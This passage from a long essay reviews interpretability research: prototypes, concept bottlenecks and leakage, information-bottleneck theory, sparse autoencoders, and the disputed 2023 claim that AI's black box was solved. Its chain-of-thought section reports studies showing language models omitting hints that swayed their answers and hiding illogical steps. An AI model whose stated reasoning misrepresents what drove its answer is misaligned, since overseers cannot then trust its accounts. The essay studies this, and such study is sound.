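At first the prototypes are only lists of numbers adjusted by training, which can't be viewed as pictures. The training procedure then replaces each one with the closest patch from a training picture of the same species, so every prototype has a photograph to go with it. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a prototype head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. These scores count directly towards the network's answer.

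Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the original. The ProtoPNet versions were between 76.1% and 80.2% accurate, ranging from 2.9 percentage points better than the original to 3.5 points worse. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on birds and 91.4% on 196 models of car, close to the best networks of the time. But the combined bird network has thirty prototypes for each species, or 6,000 before pruning.

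A person who sees two matching patches will assume they match for reasons a person could see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions. They first looked for patches that scored as highly similar but look different to people. They altered small areas of correctly classified bird pictures by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice. The networks still named the right species, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach.

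Deliberate interference like this can upset most neural networks, so the second experiment is more worrying. Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG, the common picture format, to heavily compress the training pictures for 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They then gave the trained networks compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test pictures. The copies look almost identical to a person, but the networks gave the uncompressed ones much lower similarity scores and identified them less accurately. The networks had been relying partly on traces of compression, much as ALVINN relied on grass. The explanation still showed only two matching pictures of a bird, with no sign that the compression mattered.

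Hoffmann and colleagues presented this as a reason for caution but did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They thought people would easily spot a strange match between birds but might miss one in a medical scan. Training on altered pictures made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Even a sound match can be ambiguous, because a single patch of blue feathers could stand for the colour, the texture or the part of the body. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore illustrated each prototype with several patches to make it easier to see what they share. This would not obviously help with compression, since all the patches could carry the same invisible traces.

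### Networks with named concepts

Another way to avoid ambiguity is to name the steps in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks that work in two stages. The first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. The second calculates the answer using only those predictions, not the image itself.

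There are three ways to train such a network. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts, and in sequential training it learns from the first stage's predictions. Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

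| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays and reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds. The concepts also let a user correct the network. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur, she can change that one concept and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The main drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data.

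Concept whitening is less restrictive. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replaced one layer in each of several networks that recognise types of scene, such as classrooms and patios. The new layer makes its outputs, or axes, uncorrelated, then rotates them so that pictures of a chosen concept, such as aeroplanes, score as high as possible on a particular axis. The concept pictures can come from a separate collection, so the main training data doesn't need relabelling. On Places365, a large set of scene photographs, the altered networks scored within one percentage point of the originals, which scored between 53.6% and 55.3%.

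Whitening an early layer showed that the "airplane" axis responded mostly to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. A picture of an orange sunset therefore scored high for "bed" in an early layer and higher for "airplane" in later ones. Wevolver's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The 'Black Box'* (2020) reported that the method trains a network "to show its work", but added that the sunset's path through the layers is "only a small part of what's going on". The research paper likewise describes the method as shedding light on what a network does without providing a full understanding of its computations. In the accuracy experiments, only three axes had names, and the rest of the network could use all the others.

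### What the concept scores carry

Koh and colleagues had already found that when they set λ very low on the x-ray task, substituting the true concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. The second stage must have come to depend on something in the concept scores besides the concepts.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem, known as leakage, with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a second stage that received only those true values could do no better than 50%. The network scored 69%. Its concept scores were probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a different probability from one that looks nothing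 like it. The second stage used those small differences to predict which digits were odd, even though the first stage had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but Mahinpei and colleagues supplied concepts for only two of the numbers. If one of these is positive and the other negative, the answer depends on the third. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best possible result from the two true concepts is 0.875, but the network reached 0.999. It could do this by, for example, scoring the first concept 0.8 when the third number is negative and 0.9 when it is positive. A user would read both scores as "the first number is positive" and not learn that the third had decided the answer.

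Concept whitening also leaks information. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on digits and could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other. Rounding each concept's value to yes or no removes the small differences between values, but a long enough list of these rounded values can still contain more information about the picture than the concepts' names suggest.

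Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, concluded more harshly that the learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That evidence comes from post-hoc methods, including saliency maps, so it has the same weaknesses they do. The digit experiments are more convincing because they don't depend on interpreting saliency maps.

Some researchers have tried to eliminate leakage. One design in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone, to discourage the representation from carrying other information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has listed "scales", a network that uses only the listed concepts may be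 unable to recognise reptiles. Some leakage is then necessary for accuracy, and users can still correct the concepts successfully if the network is suitably trained. This is a strong defence of leaky networks as useful tools but a weaker one of them as explanations, because Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that with an incomplete list no user can fully reconstruct the network's reasoning from the concept scores.

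### FICO's solution

Companies have also claimed to build networks that people can understand. The American credit-scoring company FICO stated in an undated article, *Deep Dive*, that it had "found a solution" to the black box nature of neural networks. Its method, called Interpretable Latent Features, limits how many inputs each hidden unit may have, with a limit of two in the article's example.

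As in NeuroRule, training includes a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A hidden unit left with one or two inputs counts as resolved. For any other unit, FICO trains a new network to reproduce that unit's output from the same inputs, again with the penalty, and repeats the process until every unit is resolved.

A network built from two-input units can still be hard to read, even though an analyst could plot what each unit does and the inputs to a credit model usually mean something to people. Every hidden unit in the exclusive-or networks has just two inputs, and a reader still has to work out what the units do together. A lender's network might have dozens of such units in several layers. Each replacement is also an approximation that could change some of the network's answers. The article reports no tests of accuracy or of whether analysts understood the result, so it describes a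 plausible method without showing that it solves the problem.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which seems like the most natural kind of explanation. This text, called a chain of thought, is also part of the computation, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and everything it has written so far is input for the next piece. But the original question is also part of the input, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

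Researchers test for this by planting hints. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now answers A, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. (Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a careful study also checks that they switch to the hinted option more often than to others.)

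*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the poor results from 2025. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time, though they were still more faithful than models without that training.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which a model took a plainly illogical step and did not acknowledge it. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 for the same model with extended reasoning, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate session to check its own work, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 cases. They took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors, but the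 evidence is rather weak because the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the reasoning a model writes before answering from the answer shown to the user, which often includes its own short explanation. The study covered 12 models with publicly available weights and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer.

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
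|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 32.9%, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. The 87.9% figure is far above the 2025 results, perhaps partly because the study looked for keywords that refer to the hint. A model can write "the professor suggests A" and then give an unrelated argument for A, which mentions the hint without showing that the model relied on it.

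A hint test only works if hints change the model's answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, an informal study on the forum LessWrong, found that such tests still worked in most of the cases it tried. According to the study, Anthropic had written in its published assessments of its newer models that the tests no longer work because the models no longer use the hints.

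A hint test can catch an explanation that leaves out a known cause, but it can't confirm that the rest of the explanation is true. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors into the written reasoning and observes whether they change what follows. If an error makes no difference, the model didn't need that step. The study found that the role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty, so a result from easy questions may not hold for hard ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole field, that each test defines faithfulness for a particular kind of task and is therefore hard to generalise to other tasks and models.

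Checking whether a model's answers are right cannot replace these tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much answers depended on written steps other than the ones that should support them. The more they depended on those other steps, the less certain the model tended to be, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. But this dependence had no consistent link with whether the answer was right, so a model's accuracy is little evidence of whether its explanations are faithful.

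## The claim that a theory of learning explains the network

Most attempts to solve the black box problem try to describe what a particular network does. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem instead proposed a theory of how all deep networks learn. They argued that a network first learns to fit the training examples, then spends most of its training discarding details that don't help it predict the answer, such as a house in the background of a photograph of a dog.

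The theory was meant to explain why large networks often generalise, meaning they do well on new examples, even though they have enough weights to memorise their training examples.

### Two numbers for each layer

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured forgetting with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two variables X and Y,

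I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

They treated all the units in a layer as one variable, T, and tracked how much information T carried during training about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct label, I(T;Y).

Take the exclusive-or network whose hidden units stand for "at least one" and "both". If its four cases are equally likely, the input contains 2 bits. The hidden units are both off in one case, both on in another, and in the other two only "at least one" is on. These three states have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, so

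I(X;T) = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits

The missing half bit is the information about which input is on when only one is. The label doesn't depend on that, so the layer still has the full 1 bit of information about the label.

Tishby and two co-authors had worked out the best possible trade-off of this kind in 1999 and called it the information bottleneck. The ideal layer minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label.

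### Fitting and compression

The main experiment used a small network with twelve on-or-off inputs and layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. The inputs represented points on a sphere, and the network had to answer yes or no according to an artificial rule that ignored rotations of the sphere. The twelve inputs had only 4,096 possible combinations, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could include all of them in their calculations. They trained 50 copies of the network, starting from different random weights, typically on 85% of the combinations.

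The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each unit's output fell into. They counted how often each combination of intervals occurred with each input and label.

In the fitting phase, which lasted for the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which took thousands more passes, they lost information about the input. They ended up very close to the theoretical best trade-off.

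Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, a training procedure that adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. At first the batches mostly push the weights in the same direction. Once the errors are small, different batches push in different directions and the weights wander. The two argued that this wandering erases irrelevant details, and they believed it largely explained why deep networks don't simply memorise. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label and made the network worse on new cases.

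*Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017) said that compression could explain the success of deep learning if its findings held for general networks and tasks. The headline of Quanta Magazine's article, *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), left out that condition. The article quoted an email in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Tishby that the idea might be the answer to a major puzzle. A blogger who reviewed the paper in a 2017 post of the same name wrote that it "fully justifies all of the excitement".

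Quanta Magazine also quoted doubts from Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, who pointed out that some very large networks seem to generalise well without a long compression phase. Tishby replied that those networks differed from standard ones. He had since seen both phases in a 330,000-connection network that recognised handwritten digits, and was "completely convinced" that the phases were general.

### Compression without forgetting

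Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, but the network still generalised well. Larger ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits showed no compression either.

A single tanh unit with one input and one weight shows why the choice of function matters. Suppose the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the 30 intervals stay the same.

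| Weight | Outputs for −2, −1, 1 and 2 | Intervals occupied | Measured information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | −1.0000, −0.9999, 0.9999, 1.0000 | 2 | 1 bit |

Training tends to increase the weights, so the measured information rises and then falls. But the unit loses no information. With a weight of 5, its outputs for inputs of 1 and 2 are still different numbers, and the next layer receives both. They count as the same only because the experimenter has put them in one interval. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its outputs for 1 and 2 move further apart as the weight grows.

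Without some rounding or added noise, the mutual information in such networks would generally be infinite for continuous inputs. But the networks themselves did no rounding, so Saxe and colleagues questioned whether compression measured this way has anything to do with how well a network generalises.

Their other experiments suggested that compression and good generalisation need not occur together. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs compressed but did noticeably worse on new cases than on training cases. Two linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged, did not compress, though one generalised well and the other badly.

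To test whether random batches cause compression, they also trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still didn't compress.

Saxe and colleagues did find that a network can lose information about irrelevant inputs. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that were only noise. The network's total information about the input rose throughout training, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell. This happened while the network was still learning from the useful inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. The result is consistent with the intuition that a network should learn to ignore irrelevant details, but the evidence for a general compression phase did not hold up.

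### An argument about measurement

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, a website where researchers discuss papers submitted to conferences. They wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases, according to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimation methods and still did not find the two phases.

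Other researchers' experiments did not settle the matter. Geiger tabulated the results in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), and Lorenzen and colleagues sorted them into six studies that found compression, six that did not and nine with mixed findings. Schwartz-Ziv himself had co-written one of the six that found no compression, and a later review he co-wrote, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), notes the inconsistent results.

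Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each unit could output only 256 values. Because this rounding was part of the network, they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. On the original task, the output layer compressed whether the hidden units used tanh or ReLU. The last hidden layer also compressed in the tanh network, but no hidden layer did in the ReLU network. These results support Saxe and colleagues' main point, but they also show that compression in the original experiment was not entirely an artefact of measurement.

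On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a layer of only two units compressed information slightly, but it was only about 90% accurate. Networks without such a narrow layer were over 95% accurate and lost so little information that the measurements stayed at their maximum. The method therefore revealed almost nothing about the more accurate networks, and Lorenzen and colleagues called it a limited tool.

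Researchers are still developing the idea. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates it in response to such criticisms. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues used a different estimate suited to large models and found both phases in the training of OLMo2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Smaller models struggled to compress. Across six families of models, those closer to the ideal trade-off tended to score higher on standard tests. This is better evidence than a network with twelve inputs can provide, but the correlation doesn't show that compression caused the higher scores. There is also reason to expect language models to retain a lot of information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that they have connections that carry information past each layer, which tend to inhibit compression, and that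 even their late layers contain very rich information.

### Why networks learn and why one network gave an answer

Even if the theory were correct, it would not explain why a particular network gave a particular output. An ideal information bottleneck in ALVINN could well have kept information about the patch of grass, because the grass helped predict the driver's steering. Both measurements could then have been ideal without showing that the network relied on grass.

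The measurements don't distinguish between the two exclusive-or networks, although the two work differently. In the network whose hidden units stand for "first without second" and "second without first", both units are off for two of the four inputs, and each is on alone for one of the other two. The hidden layer has 1.5 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, the same as in the other network.

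Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered this an advantage because it let them compare networks with different designs. They went further and argued that attempts to interpret single weights or units "can be meaningless", since a huge number of different networks perform equally well. But this doesn't follow if the goal is to understand one of those networks. Many lock designs work equally well, and a locksmith can still explain what each pin does in a particular lock.

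The phrase "black box" had come to cover two problems. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted to know why training produces networks that generalise. The other problem is how a trained network gets from one input to its output. Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks*, noting that theories of learning typically do not describe how an individual input leads to a specific output. They present their own work as a first step towards such a description for one type of network.

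### Networks with equations that can be solved

That work grew out of an earlier project at Western University in Canada. In 2025 the university announced a mathematical technique for understanding "exactly how neural networks make decisions". Lyle Muller, director of the laboratory responsible, said that solving a network's equations lets researchers "open the black box".

*Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network* (Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that divides a picture into separate objects. It has one unit for each point in the picture. A unit's state is a complex number, which has a length and an angle, like a clock hand. At each step, every unit adds up the states of the units around it, with nearer ones counting for more. The brightness of a unit's point affects how fast its angle changes. Waves of changing angles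 then travel across the picture, with a different pattern on each object. A separate program groups the points whose angles change in similar ways.

Every step is only a weighted sum, so it amounts to multiplying the list of states, x, by a fixed table of numbers, B. The state after k steps is therefore

x(k) = Bᵏx(0) = Σ λᵢᵏ cᵢ vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a pattern across the whole picture that a step only scales and turns, by a factor λᵢ, and cᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the starting state. If one pattern grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step and another shrinks by a factor of 0.9, then after 60 steps the first is about 300 times its original size and the second has almost vanished. A few patterns are enough to reproduce the waves, and the shapes of the objects are visible in these patterns. This explains how the network separates objects, and it is far more informative than a list of the network's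 connections.

The formula works because there is no tanh, ReLU or similar function between steps. With one, the patterns would interact, and nobody could calculate the result by raising each factor to a power. Liboni and colleagues also set the network's weights with a rule based on distance, searching for suitable values of its few settings, rather than having the network learn the weights from examples in the usual way. The formula doesn't cover the cut-off that removes the background between the network's two layers, or the program that groups the points at the end, though both are simple.

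The network put 93% of points in the correct group in pictures of two shapes and 86% in pictures of three. It also divided up five natural images, including photographs of coins and a bear, but it doesn't identify the objects. The claim of "complete interpretability" is reasonable for this network. *An exact mathematical description of computation with transient spatiotemporal dynamics* (Budzinski, Busch and colleagues, 2023) solves a similar network that can act as a logic gate or store a short memory. Liboni and colleagues' solution doesn't apply to Siri, ChatGPT or self-driving cars, but Western University's announcement began by mentioning them, and ZME Science reported the work as a way to look inside AI black boxes in general.

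Shikder and colleagues extended the approach to S4D, a network that other researchers had designed for practical work on long sequences. Its core is linear, but its outputs pass through a curved function. They rewrote that function as an infinite sum of powers, in which the first terms describe single waves, the next describe pairs of waves, and so on. On one real-world task, single waves accounted for 83% of the network's performance, and adding pairs raised this to 94%. The description is exact only if it includes every term, and it soon becomes long, since a hundred waves form 4,950 different pairs.

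This is the most promising of these results because S4D learns from examples and people use it. The solution still doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most large language models. Researchers mainly study the internals of transformers by trying to reverse-engineer particular trained models.

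## The claim that reverse engineering has resolved the problem

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI policy. The firm wrote that people who want AI safety guidelines often point to AI's black box nature, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements, whereas researchers who had made similar announcements about extracted rules and fuzzy logic had presented a method.

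Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, quote the sentence and report that the firm also used it in evidence to the UK Parliament. The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others.

Andreessen Horowitz submitted the British evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Yudkowsky and Soares place it after the letter to Biden, but the order is uncertain because the inquiry's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. A third version followed on 6 December, when Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, told a US Senate forum that recent advances "have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The texts share whole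 passages with the country changed, though the Lords evidence, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, still includes the statement that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

The firm needed the claim to defend open-source AI, which anyone can download and inspect. Casado argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands or even millions of people can check every line for flaws. That works for ordinary software, but nobody can find a flaw in a language model by reading its billions of weights, so his argument depended on the black box problem having been solved.

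### The replies

Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. He replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. He also called it "massively against the scientific consensus", as Lovely (2024) reports in *Lies and deception*. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work.

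Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. According to Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

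The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded British MPs. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses. It recommended stronger testing of models' outputs where nobody can follow the models' reasoning.

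### More concepts than units

The letter exaggerated, but a defender could have cited some progress. A month earlier, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published a striking result on an obstacle that had also troubled rule extraction: a single hidden unit often seems to serve several unrelated functions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

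The leading explanation was superposition. A network may have to represent far more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. For example, two units can represent three concepts if legal language sets them to (1, 0), DNA sequences to (−0.5, 0.87) and Hebrew to (−0.5, −0.87). These are arrows spaced evenly around a circle. If a text contains two of the concepts, the network adds their arrows. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's arrow and adds the products.

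| Concepts in the text | Values of the two units | Score for legal language | Score for DNA | Score for Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DNA | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Legal language and DNA | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If negative scores count as zero, as they do in a ReLU unit, the network correctly identifies a concept that appears alone. When two appear, it still identifies both, but with lower scores. When all three appear, the arrows cancel and the network detects nothing. That hardly matters if almost no text contains Hebrew, DNA and legal language together. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely appear together, which is true of most concepts.

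The first unit has the same value for DNA as for Hebrew, so someone studying that unit alone couldn't tell the two apart. Thousands of units can hold a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, a researcher should look for the arrows and ignore the single units. A sparse autoencoder does this automatically. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Call the values of the units in one layer x. The autoencoder turns them into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

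f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The entries of f are features. D is the dictionary, which holds one arrow for each feature, and training adjusts it together with W, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the example, the activity for DNA is (−0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder could represent this as one part DNA, or as two parts DNA, one part legal language and one part Hebrew, because equal parts of all three cancel out. Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the first has a total of 1 and the second a total of 4, so the penalty favours the simpler description.

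The autoencoder does not identify what its features mean. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and proposes a name. Researchers can then test the name by turning the feature up or down and checking how the original model's output changes.

### What Anthropic found in 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units. They obtained more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text. By contrast, the median hidden unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

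The best argument for Andreessen Horowitz's claim is that earlier attempts to describe networks had stalled because the units didn't correspond to human concepts, and the new procedure found parts that did. It also didn't need the list of concepts that designers of concept bottleneck models have to write in advance. Researchers could check the parts by intervening on them, which is better evidence than a plausible picture. The remaining problem seemed to be one of scale.

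Anthropic's next major paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), supported much of this argument. It reported up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

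But that paper came out in May 2024, half a year after the letter. In November 2023 the evidence came from a one-layer model with no practical use. The features in the later paper were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They expected that finding a full set of features with their methods would take far more computing power than training the model had. A list of features also doesn't explain how the model uses them. Chris Olah, who led the work, told The New York Times that many challenges lay ahead, though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock.

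The second half of Olah's remark is optimistic, but it falls far short of a claim that the problem is resolved, so the exaggeration is the firm's own.

### How much of the model the features capture

An autoencoder's rebuilt activity is never quite the same as the original. To test whether the difference matters, researchers can put the rebuilt activity back into the language model and let it continue running. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this typically made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for replacing the activity at one layer, and a study of how features interact across the model would have to replace it at several.

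Papers on autoencoders often made the loss in performance look small. A model's prediction error falls quickly early in training and very slowly later, so a modest rise in error can cancel the gains from most of the computing power used in training. Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq, while Nanda thought the rise in error was hard to convert reliably into computing power and that autoencoders could still be useful. The test resembles the fidelity scores used in rule extraction, and by that standard the features left out much of what made the model better than one trained with far less computing power.

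Rebuilding a model's activity accurately wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial activity built from known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to analyze than a real model. But nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a researcher who saw only the 71% might well be satisfied.

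By January 2025 researchers in the field knew these difficulties well, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) catalogued them. The paper's many co-authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, so it is hard to argue that only outsiders thought the problem unsolved.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

Nobody can check features against the truth in a real model, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders reveal what a model represents, they should help with some task that people already care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on one such task, detecting harmful user requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models.

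The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. A probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activity, using weights learned from labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless requests. The team expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas a probe can pick them up. They trained both methods on 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training), and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that neither method had seen.

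Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. The best single feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe when the jailbreaks changed. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

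The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This barely changed the score on familiar data but lowered it by 0.048 on unfamiliar data (where 1 is perfect), so the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probes needed.

Smith and colleagues cautioned that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail this test. They also noted that a probe's success shows only that the information is present, and that the model may not use it in the same way. Still, they knew of few cases in which autoencoders beat a simple alternative, and they doubted whether a model contains a definite set of "true concepts" to find. They decided to give the technique lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

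The one success came when the team looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples and found one that responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the probe. This was the same sort of fault as ALVINN's reliance on grass, and a probe alone wouldn't have revealed it, because a probe is a list of unlabelled weights.

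Even this advantage may be smaller than it looks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with simple methods on many data sets. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of simple methods did not consistently improve results, and simple methods could find accidental patterns about as well. An informal account of the work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how the researchers had wanted autoencoders to do better, but promising results kept disappearing whenever they tried hard to find a good rival method.

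### Tracing a circuit

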